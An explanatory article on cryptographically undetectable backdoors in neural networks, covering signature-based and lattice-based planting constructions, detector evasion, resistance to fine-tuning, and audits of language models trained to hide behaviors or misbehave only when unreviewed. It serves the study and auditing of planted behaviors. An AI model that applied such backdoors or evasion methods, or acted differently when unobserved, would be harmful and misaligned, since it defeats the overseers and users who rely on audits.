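# Cryptographically undetectable planted behaviors in neural networks, and the limit they set on recovering hidden rules

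## What does it mean for a planted behavior to be undetectable?

A planted behavior, which computer security researchers usually call a backdoor, is one that someone deliberately builds into a neural network and that appears only on particular inputs. For some years researchers hid such behaviors by trial and error, and other researchers wrote detectors that caught many of them. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) defined "undetectable" mathematically and proved that undetectable planted behaviors exist if certain long-tested cryptographic assumptions hold.

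The definition also matters outside security. Researchers plant secret rules in networks to test whether anyone can recover them, and a proof of undetectability limits how well anyone can do.

### Weights, triggers and keys

A neural network is a mathematical function that layers of simple units compute. Each connection between units has a number called its weight, and the weights and the layout of the connections together determine what the network does with every input. A training program sets the weights by running the network on examples, comparing its outputs with the right answers, and adjusting the weights a little at a time until the errors shrink. Because no person chooses the weights, someone can have all of them and still not know why the network gives the answers it does.

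Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier, a network that sorts inputs into categories, to approve or refuse loans based on an applicant's name, age, income, address and requested amount. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on applications it withheld from the company, but this check rarely tests unusual inputs. A dishonest company could make the classifier approve any application after a tiny change, for instance to the last digits of the requested amount, and then sell customers a "profile-cleaning" service that makes the change.

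The company is the planter, and whoever examines the finished network for the bank is the analyst. The altered digits are a trigger, meaning an input, or a change to an input, that makes the planted behavior appear. The company also holds a key, the secret information it uses to work out which digits to alter on any application. The hidden rule is the rule the network follows, "approve whenever the digits carry the mark."

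### Blinded extraction challenges

Fraud is only one reason to plant a rule. Neural networks pick up patterns in data that people have missed, and some researchers would like to learn those patterns without letting the network make decisions. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes one such plan, called "microscope AI". Developers train a model to predict some body of data, use transparency tools to verify that it performs no optimization of its own, and use the same tools to learn what it has picked up about the data. People then use that knowledge to make better-informed decisions themselves. The plan is appealing because the model never has to act in the world. Modest versions already exist. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites researchers who extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a game-playing program, and taught them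 to top grandmasters.

A rule extracted from a network that learned from natural data is hard to check because no one knows the correct rule. In a blinded extraction challenge, the organizers avoid this problem by planting a rule themselves. They give the network to analysts without telling them the rule, then score the analysts' account against it.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a large recent example. It includes 56 language models, each given one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a bias against AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained not to confess it. An AI analyst questions the target model, uses whatever tool the organizers have given it, and submits ten guesses, and another model judges whether any is correct. With ordinary chat alone, the analyst succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, in which an auxiliary model writes many varied scraps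 of text for the target to continue, raised that to 58.0%. On the group of models that proved hardest to audit, the average over all tools was 22.2%. Human teams have also played such games, and in one of them three out of four teams found the hidden objective, but a team can play a given game only once because afterwards it has seen the answer.

For the benchmark *Pando* (2026), researchers drew random decision trees over ten named fields and fine-tuned language models (continued their training on a special data set) until each model's yes-or-no answers followed its tree. They trained the rule into the weights because analysts could simply read a rule in the prompt. They also wanted a rule that questioning alone would not reveal, since otherwise the score would measure skill at asking questions. An analyst succeeds by predicting the model's decisions on new inputs. *How to train your model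 organism* (2026) follows the same protocol, in which one AI agent states a rule after seeing ten decisions and a tool's output, and a second agent applies that rule to 90 unseen cases. Simple baselines show how well an analyst can do with the observed answers alone.

### The definition of 2022

Goldwasser and colleagues build their definition from three efficient procedures. In cryptography, a procedure is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem.

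- **Train** is the honest procedure. It takes samples of labeled data and returns a classifier *h*, whose output on any input is +1 or −1.
- **Backdoor** takes the same kind of samples and returns a classifier *g* together with a key.
- **Activate** takes an input *x* and the key and returns a new input *x′*. The distance between *x* and *x′* is at most a fixed bound γ, and *g*(*x′*) = −*g*(*x*).

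In the bank example, Train is the algorithm the company promised to run, Backdoor is the one it ran, and Activate is the profile-cleaning service. In a variant for networks that output any number between −1 and +1, the key holder can choose either extreme and get an output close to it.

The planted behavior is undetectable if, for every data distribution, no efficient algorithm can distinguish classifiers produced by Backdoor from those produced by Train. So if Train produces accurate classifiers, Backdoor must too, because otherwise an accuracy test would tell them apart. Triggers must therefore be vanishingly rare among ordinary inputs.

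"Cannot tell" has an exact meaning, which a game makes clear. A referee flips a coin and, depending on the result, runs either Train or Backdoor, keeping any key to himself. He passes the network to a distinguisher, an algorithm that answers either "planted" or "clean". The distinguisher's advantage is the gap between two rates:

advantage = | Pr["planted" on a planted network] − Pr["planted" on a clean network] |

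An algorithm that outputs "planted" for every network labels all the planted ones correctly but has an advantage of zero, because it also labels every clean one "planted". An algorithm that outputs "planted" for 52% of planted networks and 50% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.02. If a fair coin decides whether the network is planted or clean, this second algorithm is right 51% of the time.

Cryptographers would count a planted behavior as detected by an algorithm with an advantage of 0.02, even though that advantage is nearly useless on a single network. Suppose the company delivers 10,000 networks, each produced independently. The algorithm should output "planted" about 5,200 times if the company is dishonest and about 5,000 times if it is honest, and chance typically shifts the count by only about 50 in either direction. The analyst can then be almost certain whether the company is planting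 the behavior.

For this reason the definition allows only a negligible advantage. Let *n* be the security parameter, a number that the planter can raise to make the hidden structure harder to find. A quantity is negligible if, for every polynomial in *n*, it is smaller than 1 divided by that polynomial once *n* is large enough. An advantage of 1/*n*² is not negligible. At *n* = 100 it is only 0.0001, but by the counting above, an analyst could magnify it with on the order of *n*⁴ networks, which is a polynomial number. An advantage of 2^−*n* is about 10^−30 at the same *n*, and magnifying it would take about 4^*n* networks. The guarantee describes what happens as *n* grows and does not, without further work, give a figure for one particular network of fixed size.

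### Why the proofs need assumptions

Most of these results hold only against efficient distinguishers, because an analyst with unlimited time could often try every possible key. A planted behavior is computationally undetectable if no efficient distinguisher has more than a negligible advantage, and statistically undetectable if no distinguisher does, whatever its computing power. Goldwasser and colleagues define computational undetectability and prove that their backdoors have it.

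Like cryptography, the theorems rest on hardness assumptions, which are claims that no efficient algorithm solves a given problem. Mathematicians have tested these assumptions for a long time, but nobody has proved them. Some of the 2022 results assume only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert. Others need more specific assumptions, such as that no efficient algorithm, even a quantum one, can solve certain problems about finding or measuring short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in a space of many dimensions.

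The proof uses a reduction, which turns any successful distinguisher into an algorithm that solves the problem assumed to be hard. If the problem is hard, no such distinguisher exists. A working detector for one of the lattice-based constructions would therefore be important outside machine learning too, because encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same family of problems.

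### What the analyst may look at

The distinguishing game is the same for each form of undetectability, but the distinguisher's access to the network varies. With black-box access, it can only submit inputs and observe outputs. With white-box access, it receives the network's full description, including every weight. Goldwasser and colleagues also define a weaker form in which the distinguisher sees only averages, such as the classifier's expected error. They use "black-box" and "white-box" to describe the analyst's powers, while elsewhere in the security literature the terms often describe the attacker's.

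A construction based on digital signatures meets the black-box standard for any classifier, but someone who inspects the network's internals may well notice the added components. The 2022 constructions that meet the white-box standard apply to networks with a single hidden layer.

Researchers who audit language models use "black-box" and "white-box" a little differently. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) calls a method black-box if it feeds text into the model and samples what comes next, even in unusual ways such as writing the beginning of the model's own reply, and white-box if it reads the model's internal states. These categories group particular tools, whereas white-box undetectability in the cryptographic sense covers every algorithm that runs in polynomial time, including those nobody has invented yet. It is therefore a much stronger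 claim than a report that all the current tools failed.

### Detecting, eliciting, recovering, neutralizing

An analyst can want four different things from a suspect network, and success at one of them does not bring the rest.

Detection only requires telling that something is planted. The bank's analyst might conclude that the company tampered with the classifier without knowing which applicants benefit. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tested a similar case in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They trained five language models to misbehave, for example by leaving out warnings of obvious danger, only when the instructions indicated that nobody would review the reply. They also trained five control models to behave well throughout. Ten prompting attacks drew out the bad behavior from both groups at indistinguishable rates. They then fine-tuned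 5% of the parameters on blatant examples of the behavior, without the trigger, and in all five pairs the planted model came to show the behavior more strongly than its control. This test can tell the two apart without revealing the trigger, but the tester must already suspect a particular behavior, since the examples must display that behavior or something related to it.

Elicitation means making the behavior appear. An analyst who comes across an altered application and sees a refusal turn into an approval has elicited the behavior, but may still not know which digits caused the change. In one experiment by Cywiński and colleagues, a model is trained to give hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever writing it. The most effective techniques in their tests began the model's reply with the first words of a confession and let the model finish the sentence.

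Recovering a hidden rule means stating it. When the secret is one word, eliciting it is nearly the same as recovering it, but for most behaviors an investigator can elicit the behavior without recovering the rule. One of the models that Sheshadri and colleagues built grows drastically more peppy as a conversation goes on. Summaries of its conversations explicitly described the rising enthusiasm, but the investigating agents read them as evidence of sycophancy and gave the wrong answer.

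Neutralization means removing a planted behavior's effect without having to detect it. If the bank rounds every requested amount to the nearest hundred before the classifier receives it, any trigger in the last digits disappears, and the bank never finds out whether there was one. Goldwasser and colleagues prove more generally that averaging a network's outputs over many slightly perturbed copies of an input removes the effect of any trigger whose change to the input is much smaller than the perturbation. Larger perturbations reduce accuracy, and a planter who knows their size in advance can prepare a larger trigger. Or Zamir, one of the four researchers, compared neutralization to hand sanitizer in Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*, because people can clean their hands without knowing that they are dirty.

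Undetectability also limits the recovery of hidden rules. Suppose an efficient method recovered the rules from planted networks, and the analyst could check each answer by testing its predictions on the network. If the method's answers failed this check on clean networks, the method and the check together would distinguish planted networks from clean ones with a large advantage, which would contradict undetectability. The same argument applies to elicitation. It requires that the analyst can check the answer and that clean networks do not pass the same check, so the consequences for a blinded extraction challenge depend on whether both conditions hold. Being able to detect a planted network does not imply being able to recover its rule, because a network can be easy to recognize as planted while its rule remains hard to find. The argument also does not rule out neutralization, which does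 not require deciding whether the network is planted.

### Undetectable compared with what?

A planted behavior is undetectable only relative to a clean reference, the distribution of honestly produced networks with which the analyst compares the planter's networks. If the reference changes, the same planted network can go from invisible to obvious. Goldwasser and colleagues give an example in discussing earlier work by Moitra, Mossel and Sandon, who designed models that fit their training data, mislabel nearly everything else, and are still indistinguishable from models that generalize well. Those models are obfuscated programs, meaning programs rewritten to hide their workings. Ordinary training does not produce obfuscated programs, so the models stand out among ordinary networks, but they would not stand out among honest networks that had also been obfuscated.

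What counts as evidence also depends on the choice of reference. Classifiers from ordinary training commonly have adversarial examples, which are slightly changed inputs that they misclassify. Finding one in a suspect network is therefore little evidence of planting, unless clean networks lack them. Goldwasser and colleagues consider an ideal Train that returns classifiers with no adversarial examples. If a planter has an undetectable Backdoor for that Train, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the planted classifier from the perfectly robust one, even though the planted classifier has an adversarial example close to every input.

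Practical audits have the same dependence. In their first experiment, Kane and colleagues had control models because they had made them. When they dropped the controls, they instead compared how readily one model learns different behaviors. With 5% of the trainable parameters of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an openly released language model, fine-tuning recovered 64% of the effect of full fine-tuning for a behavior the model was already known to have, claiming to have run code that it never ran. For angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, the figure was zero. The researchers use these last two behaviors as the reference because they believe the model lacks them, so the conclusion depends on that belief being correct.

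Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge a related problem in their benchmark. They did not remove the quirks that their base model, Llama 3.3 70B, had before they planted new ones, so an investigating agent can report a real quirk and still lose the round.

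## How can a rule be visible in the weights and still impossible to trigger?

The simplest planted behavior that Goldwasser and colleagues describe needs no cryptography. The planter takes a finished network and adds a small circuit that computes a checksum, here a yes-or-no test on the whole input. The combined network gives the original network's answer unless the input passes the test, in which case the circuit replaces that answer with one the planter has chosen.

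The test depends only on the signs of the coordinates, the numbers that make up the input. The planter divides the coordinates into *n* groups of nearly equal size and draws a secret string of *n* random bits, one for each group. For each group, the circuit checks whether the number of non-negative coordinates is odd or even. The input passes only if all *n* results match the secret string. The sign of one coordinate, which the planter picks in advance, encodes the desired answer.

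Anyone who knows the string and the groups can make any input pass by flipping the sign of one number in each group that does not match. At *n* = 128, this changes at most 129 numbers, including the one that carries the answer, and the input may contain many thousands.

An analyst who can only query the network has to find the string by guessing. Each group matches by chance half the time, so a given input passes with probability 2^−128, or about 3 in 10^39. A failed query rules out at most one of the 2^128 possible strings, so the chance of finding the string within 10^12 queries is about 3 in 10^27. At a trillion queries a second, trying half of the strings would take about 5 × 10^18 years.

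The checksum gives no protection against someone who reads the weights. The extra circuit stands out and contains the secret string, so that person learns everything the planter knows and can immediately trigger the planted behavior on any input.

Backdoors that come from ordinary fine-tuning can have the same weakness. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained small language models to agree with a user's wrong answer whenever the prompt contained a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". Without running the suspect model, Khilar's method subtracts the weights of a trusted base model from the suspect's weights, measures how strongly the difference acts on each token (a word or word fragment) in the vocabulary, and compares the result with the same measurement on a few clean fine-tuned models. For "Quartz ledger:" the top candidate out of 49,152 tokens was "ledger".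 The top candidate was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, which were in two models of about 360 million parameters each. An analyst who has "ledger" can soon find a working trigger by trying likely completions until the model misbehaves.

That evidence comes from one author's tests on small models, and a planter who knows the method can evade it. When Khilar added the statistic to the training objective as a penalty, the method identified the trigger in none of eight models, and the backdoors worked as well as before. But the trigger still ranked first at some individual place in each model's weights.

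To keep an analyst who can read the rule from finding its triggers, a planter needs a test that anyone can run but only the planter can pass.

### Digital signatures

Cryptographers have had such a test since the 1970s. A digital signature scheme consists of three efficient algorithms. Key generation produces a signing key, which its owner keeps secret, and a verification key, which the owner can publish. Signing takes a message and the signing key and returns a signature, which is a string of bits. Verification takes a message, a signature and the verification key, and accepts or rejects.

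A phone, for example, holds its manufacturer's verification key and installs an update only if that key verifies the update's signature. Millions of people own a phone with that key in it, but the key doesn't let them sign an update.

This is safe because the signatures are unforgeable. A forger with the verification key may request signatures on any messages it chooses, as many as it can handle in polynomial time. It succeeds if it then produces a valid message-signature pair that it did not receive, even if the pair is just a new signature on an old message. The scheme is strongly unforgeable if every efficient forger succeeds with only negligible probability. Such schemes exist if one-way functions exist, so the signature backdoor relies on the weakest assumption in the 2022 paper.

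### The signature backdoor, step by step

The planter starts with any classifier *h* and proceeds as follows.

1. The planter generates a pair of keys, keeps the signing key, and writes the verification key into the network.
2. The new network reads every input as three parts (*w*, *y*, *σ*). Most of the input is *w*, a single bit is *y*, and the last *n* bits are *σ*.
3. Beside *h*, a verifier checks whether *σ* is a valid signature on the message (*w*, *y*).
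4. If the verifier rejects, the network outputs *h*'s answer. If it accepts, the network outputs +1 when *y* is 0 and −1 when *y* is 1.

To trigger the behavior on an input, the holder of the signing key leaves *w* unchanged, sets *y* to the answer they want, signs (*w*, *y*), and writes the signature over the last *n* bits. This changes at most *n* + 1 bits of the input. When the inputs are real numbers, the plus or minus signs of some coordinates can encode the bits.

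The input must have room for the signature. A loan application with five short fields might not have enough, but an image has plenty. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) hides both the message and its signature in the lowest-order bits of an image's pixels.

The verifier can be built into the network with little or no added depth. Goldwasser and colleagues extend the signature to include a record of every step of its own verification. The network can then check all the steps in parallel and accept only if every one is correct, which takes a fixed number of layers. With one family of lattice-based signatures, the verifier fits in four layers, so a network that already has four or more keeps its depth.

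### Why finding a trigger would mean forging a signature

Suppose an efficient procedure, given the planted network and its weights, found an input on which the network differs from *h*. The two networks agree on every input that the verifier rejects, so this input must contain a valid signature.

A forger could use that procedure to forge a signature. The forger needs only the verification key to build the planted network around *h*. They then run the procedure on the network and split the resulting input into (*w*, *y*) and *σ*, which together form the forgery. If the procedure is efficient, so is the forger. Unforgeability means that an efficient forger almost never succeeds, so an efficient procedure almost never succeeds either.

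The weights do not help anyone find a trigger, because the only part of the planter's secret setup that they contain is the verification key, and unforgeability is defined against a forger who already has that key. The proof therefore covers every efficient search for a trigger, including gradient-based searches that use the weights.

Black-box undetectability follows, because a distinguisher that can only submit queries can detect a difference between the planted network and *h* only if one of its queries contains a valid signature.

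Triggers exist close to every input. With unlimited time, an analyst could find one by trying all 2^*n* possible values of *σ* on a given message until one passed. The theorem rules out only efficient methods of finding one.

### Reading the rule without being able to use it

Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the verifier from someone who reads the weights. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) judge in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that white-box inspection would easily find it.

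An analyst who finds the verifier can write down the hidden rule in full: "If the last *n* bits are a valid signature on the rest under this key, output the answer that *y* encodes; otherwise classify as usual." The analyst can then correctly predict whether any input, including one prepared by the key holder, will trigger the planted behavior. But without the signing key, neither the analyst nor anyone else can produce an input that triggers it.

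In the terms of the previous section, this analyst has detected the planted behavior and recovered its rule but cannot elicit it. With the peppy language model of Sheshadri and colleagues, the behavior was elicited but its rule was not recovered, so either can happen without the other.

An analyst who cannot trigger the behavior but understands the verifier can still cut the verifier out of the network, or run it on incoming inputs and refuse any that pass. If the planter denies everything, however, the analyst can point to the circuit but cannot demonstrate the behavior. The circuit may also have an innocent purpose. Ngo and colleagues propose the same design as a watermark that lets an owner prove a stolen network is theirs, and as a way to check that a user is authorized or to trace who leaked a model.

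The scoring method could therefore decide the result of a blinded extraction challenge. Suppose the organizers plant a signature verifier and, as in *Pando*, score analysts on how well they predict the network's answers to new inputs. On ordinary inputs, an analyst who never noticed the verifier does as well as one who understood it completely. If the organizers use their signing key to include triggered inputs, only the analyst who understood the verifier predicts those correctly. If they ask for a working trigger instead, both analysts fail.

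The analyst can read the rule only if the planter left the verifier in readable form. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, is more cautious than Eggen and colleagues on this point, and notes that a verifier written into visible weights need not be efficiently recoverable. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest, but could not prove, that their lattice-based verifiers would look more like naturally trained networks than an arbitrary verification circuit would. Their constructions that are provably hidden from someone reading the weights work on a different principle.

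### Seeing triggers does not help anyone make new ones

A planter who uses a planted behavior reveals triggers. In the bank example, every customer of the profile-cleaning service sees their application before and after the change. With the checksum, customers could work out how to alter other applications if they collected enough altered ones. The white-box constructions in the 2022 paper are more fragile because their trigger always adds the same list of numbers to the input. Anyone with one application from before and after the change can subtract one version from the other to get the key.

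A signature depends on the message it signs. If a customer copies the signature from a friend's application onto their own, the verifier rejects it because the rest of their application is different. Even a thousand customers who pooled their altered applications could not produce another validly signed one.

Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability. Their definition compares two attackers. Both have the network, but only one can also request triggers for inputs of its choice. Each has to produce two inputs that are close together and receive different answers, and the one who can request triggers may not hand back a trigger it received. The planted behavior is non-replicable if requesting triggers raises the chance of success by at most a negligible amount.

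The definition is comparative because most classifiers have ordinary adversarial examples, which an attacker may be able to find without help. A definition that required every attacker to fail might be impossible to satisfy.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove in two steps that the signature backdoor is non-replicable. First, the attacker's new trigger cannot contain a valid signature, because that would be a forgery. Second, an attacker with only the network does not need the planter's help. This attacker can generate a fresh pair of keys, put the new verification key into a copy of the network, and use the new signing key to make the triggers it would otherwise have requested from the planter. The pair of inputs this attack produces does not depend on a valid signature, so it also works on the original network.

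The result is clearest when honest training produces classifiers with no adversarial examples. Every input to the network with the planted behavior then has a trigger nearby, but an outsider cannot find a new trigger even after watching the key holder produce thousands of them.

Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a planted behavior could be both non-replicable and white-box undetectable. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) gives a construction with both properties, assuming that a strong kind of obfuscation exists and that the honest developer also obfuscates the finished network.

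### Fine-tuning leaves the verifier in place

The bank might try to remove a planted behavior by training the network further on its own data. The usual method, gradient descent, moves each weight slightly in whichever direction reduces the error. If small changes to a weight don't affect the error, the weight stays where it is.

The bank's training does not change most natural versions of the signature verifier. The bank cannot produce a valid signature, so the verifier rejects every input in the bank's data. If the verifier ends in a unit that outputs zero whenever it rejects, small changes to the verifier's weights leave that output at zero. Training then adjusts only the rest of the network.

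Goldwasser and colleagues also prove, more generally, that any network can be converted into one that computes the same function, is only a constant factor larger and one layer deeper, and does not change under gradient descent, whatever loss function the trainer uses. The new network contains three copies of the old one and a final unit that takes a majority vote. Changing one weight in one copy affects at most that copy's answer, and the other two outvote it. The final unit's own weights have enough slack that small changes do not alter the vote. The derivative for every weight is therefore zero.

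A planter would probably not want to use the general theorem in practice. If a bank fine-tuned such a network, the error would stay exactly the same throughout training, which should make the bank suspicious. The verifier's natural persistence is harder to notice because the rest of the network learns normally.

Either form of persistence protects against gradient descent only. An analyst who finds the verifier can delete it. Someone who suspects nothing in particular can train a fresh network on the old network's answers to ordinary inputs (distillation). None of those inputs would contain a valid signature, so nothing in its training would teach the new network the verifier. Ngo and colleagues claim that their watermark does not fade under fine-tuning, because their verifier is a separate block that does not depend on the classifier's weights, but they acknowledge that it does not protect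 against distillation.

Persistence also suggests a limit on the fine-tuning test of Kane and colleagues. Their planted models learned the behavior through training, but a signature verifier receives no gradient from examples without valid signatures, so fine-tuning on such examples would probably not strengthen the planted behavior.

Changing any bit of a signature normally makes it invalid, and rounding the input would change some of those bits. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the planter can store the signature with an error-correcting code, which adds extra bits so that the network can reconstruct the signature after some damage. The trigger then survives any change to the input that is much smaller than the trigger itself.

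### Planted behavior in language models

*Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to language models. As Eggen and colleagues describe it, the paper builds cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the architecture of most current language models. The researchers compile these functions, which means they translate a program into weights instead of training the network to perform it. Draguns and colleagues claim that no efficient adversary can elicit the planted behavior, even with white-box access.

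If the claim holds, it applies to the elicitation techniques that language model auditors rely on. For example, starting the model's reply with a confession, as Cywiński and colleagues did, works only if the model will output the secret without a cryptographic key.

Eggen and colleagues also point out that the construction does not achieve full white-box undetectability. Unelicitability requires only that no efficient algorithm can make the behavior appear, whereas white-box undetectability also depends on which clean models the planted model is compared with. If those are language models from ordinary training, a compiled circuit could reveal the planted model. As with the signature backdoor, someone could then recognize that a behavior had been planted but still be unable to elicit it.

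Both constructions require a planter who can edit the network directly. Many real attacks on language models instead poison the training data by adding examples that pair triggered inputs with the response the planter wants. Kaneko proves that if a rule for recognizing triggers is too hard to learn from labeled examples, this method cannot install it. If training on labeled examples does install a rule, a defender with the same number of labeled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too.

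Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 integers between 0 and 1,023. The rule multiplied each integer by a secret weight, added the products, took the remainder after division by 1,024, and fired if the remainder was at least 512. In an easy version, only one secret position counted. In a hard version, every position had a random secret weight, which made recovering the rule a problem related to lattice-based encryption.

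With 10,000 triggered training examples, the attacker's models learned the easy rule and classified new inputs with an accuracy between 0.86 and 0.94, where 0.5 is guessing. The defender's models scored between 0.85 and 0.93. With the hard rule, both sides' models scored between 0.48 and 0.51. The attacker's models had memorized much of their training data but had not learned the rule. The experiment shows what fine-tuning fails to learn, but it gives little evidence about what a determined codebreaker could do, because lists of 16 numbers are too short for real cryptographic security.

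Kaneko's theorem is about reconstructing the rule, which Kaneko distinguishes from eliciting a trigger. It also assumes that the defender already has representative examples of triggers. It does not rule out a rule that the defender can recover but not trigger, which signatures make possible. If poisoned data did install a signature verifier, a defender with enough labeled examples could learn to recognize valid signatures but still could not sign anything.

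## How can a rule be hidden from an analyst who reads every weight?

The signature verifier is easy to see because the planter has to add it to the network. Goldwasser and colleagues also describe two constructions in which the planter adds nothing. The planted network has the same layout and number of weights as a clean one. The honest algorithm trains it on the honest data, and the planter tampers only with the random numbers that the algorithm uses.

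### Learning over random features

Training usually adjusts every weight in a network, but learning over random features adjusts only the last layer. The algorithm draws the weights of a single hidden layer at random and never changes them. Each unit in that layer turns the input into one number, called a feature. The last layer multiplies each feature by a trained weight, adds the results, and outputs +1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative. Well-understood methods find the last layer's weights quickly, and with enough random features the classifier can still learn complicated patterns.

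The best-known version, which Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht proposed in 2007, uses Random Fourier Features. The input *x* is a list of *d* numbers, and hidden unit *i* has its own list of *d* weights, *g*ᵢ. The algorithm draws each weight from the standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. For a whole list, mathematicians write this distribution as N(0, I). The algorithm also draws a phase *b*ᵢ evenly between 0 and 1. With *m* hidden units, the features and the classifier are:

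φᵢ(*x*) = cos(2π(⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩ + *b*ᵢ))

*h*(*x*) = sign(*w*₁φ₁(*x*) + *w*₂φ₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₘφₘ(*x*))

The inner product ⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩ multiplies each weight in *g*ᵢ by the matching input number and adds up the products. The *w*ᵢ are the trained weights.

A cosine repeats after a full turn, so only the fractional part of ⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩ + *b*ᵢ affects the feature. Values of 0.1 and 3.1 both give a feature of 0.81. Adding half a turn flips the sign, because cos(2π(*t* + ½)) = −cos(2π*t*), so a value of 3.6 gives −0.81.

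Suppose some list of numbers *K* has an inner product with every *g*ᵢ that is a whole number plus one half, such as 3.5 or −0.5. Adding *K* to any input then reverses the sign of every feature, which reverses the sign of the total and so the classifier's answer. Honestly drawn weights almost never have a short *K* of this kind, because its *d* numbers would have to satisfy *m* conditions, and *m* is larger than *d*. The planter instead chooses *K* first and then draws weights that fit it. To catch the planter, an analyst has to tell those weights from honest ones.

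### Continuous Learning With Errors

Cryptographers had already studied a closely related task called Learning With Errors (LWE), which Oded Regev introduced in 2005. Someone has a secret list of whole numbers and publishes many linear equations about it, each with a small random error. The equations use modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. Anyone could find the list by elimination, as in school algebra, if the equations had no errors, but nobody knows an efficient method when they do, even for a quantum computer.

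Bruna, Regev and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous LWE*, replaced the whole numbers with real ones. A sample in Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE) is a pair (*y*, *z*):

*y* ~ N(0, I),  *z* = γ⟨*y*, *s*⟩ + *e* mod 1

The secret *s* is a direction, written as a vector of *d* numbers with length 1. The factor γ determines how quickly *z* cycles as *y* moves along *s*. The error *e* is Gaussian with a small standard deviation β, and "mod 1" means keeping only the fractional part. The solver has to distinguish these pairs from pairs in which *z* is a random number between 0 and 1, unrelated to *y*.

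If we generate many pairs and keep only the lists *y* whose *z* is close to ½, the kept lists look like ordinary Gaussian lists in every direction at right angles to *s*. Along *s* they lie in thin, evenly spaced layers, because γ⟨*y*, *s*⟩ must be close to a whole number plus one half. Bruna and colleagues call the version with layers at whole numbers "Gaussian pancakes". Goldwasser and colleagues moved the layers by half a step, which gives exactly the weights the planter needs, with *K* = γ*s*.

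Bruna and colleagues proved that CLWE and the pancake version are hard if certain lattice problems are, such as estimating the shortest distance between two distinct points of a lattice to within a polynomial factor. If γ is at least 2√*d* and the ratio γ/β grows at most polynomially, any efficient algorithm that solves CLWE on randomly generated samples would yield an efficient quantum algorithm that solves these problems on every lattice.

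*Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE* (2022) gives a more direct proof that starts from the original LWE problem. Together with earlier results, it removes the need for a quantum computer, so an efficient classical algorithm for CLWE would give an efficient classical algorithm for worst-case lattice problems.

Here too, the planter has to include a small error in every inner product, because an efficient algorithm by Bruna and colleagues finds the secret when β is zero.

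### From pancakes to a planted behavior

The planter proceeds as follows.

1. The planter picks a random direction *s* and keeps *K* = γ*s* as the key, with γ = 2√*d*.
2. The planter draws each hidden unit's weights *g*ᵢ from the pancake distribution for *s* instead of from N(0, I).
3. The planter draws the phases and trains the last layer exactly as the honest algorithm would.

To trigger the behavior, the key holder adds *K* to the input. Because ⟨*g*ᵢ, *K*⟩ is almost exactly *r* + ½ for some whole number *r*, each feature becomes:

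φᵢ(*x* + *K*) ≈ cos(2π(⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩ + *b*ᵢ + *r* + ½)) = −φᵢ(*x*)

All the features reverse together, and so does the answer.

The small errors could spoil this only for inputs whose total was already close to zero. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that honest training keeps the total at least some minimum distance from zero, though that distance may shrink polynomially as the network grows. The planter can make the errors smaller than any chosen inverse polynomial, so their sum always stays below that distance.

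In this basic form, the trigger changes every number in the input. To change fewer, the planter places the layers in a small random set of coordinates and draws all the other weights honestly. With an input of 10,000 numbers, for example, the key might change only 100 of them and have a length of 20. The proof relies on the hardness of CLWE in 100 dimensions instead of 10,000, so making the trigger less conspicuous weakens the guarantee.

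### A detector would solve lattice problems

An efficient distinguisher that could tell planted networks from clean ones by reading their weights could also be used to tell pancakes from ordinary Gaussian lists. Anyone could take *m* unlabeled lists, use them as the weights of a hidden layer, draw the phases, and train the last layer honestly. The result would be exactly a clean network if the lists were ordinary and exactly a planted one if they were pancakes. Running the distinguisher on this network would therefore identify the lists with the same advantage that it has on networks, and lattice problems would have an efficient solution.

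Everything after the draw is the same public procedure in both cases, so the proof holds for any data and any efficient method of training the last layer that keeps the totals away from zero, including methods meant to guarantee robustness to small changes in the input. It still holds if the analyst has the training data and the random numbers the planter used.

An efficient analyst can't recover the rule "adding *K* reverses the answer" either, because both conditions from the first section hold. An analyst with a candidate for *K* can check it by taking its inner product with every *g*ᵢ, and in a clean network, a list of *g*ᵢ that long almost never has any candidate that passes. An analyst could read the rule in a signature verifier but not use it, whereas with the pancakes no efficient analyst can even state the rule, although it is simple and every weight is available.

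### Why spectral tests fail

Some detectors of planted behavior use spectral methods, which look for a direction in which a set of numbers varies unusually. An analyst could apply these methods to the hidden weights by computing their covariance matrix, which gives the variance in every direction.

The pancakes have almost exactly the variance of an ordinary Gaussian in every direction, including *s*. The planter gathers the bell curve along *s* into narrow ridges, but the ridges are so close together that averages across them hardly change. Bruna and colleagues describe an algorithm that solves CLWE by computing the covariance, but its running time is about *e*^(γ²). With *d* = 100, γ is 20, so the running time is about *e*^400, which is more than 10^173.

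Bruna and colleagues prove, without any hardness assumption, that a method that learns about the samples only through averages needs more than polynomial resources, however it chooses what to average. Goldwasser and colleagues take this as evidence that many families of detectors fail, including spectral methods and tests that use low-degree polynomials.

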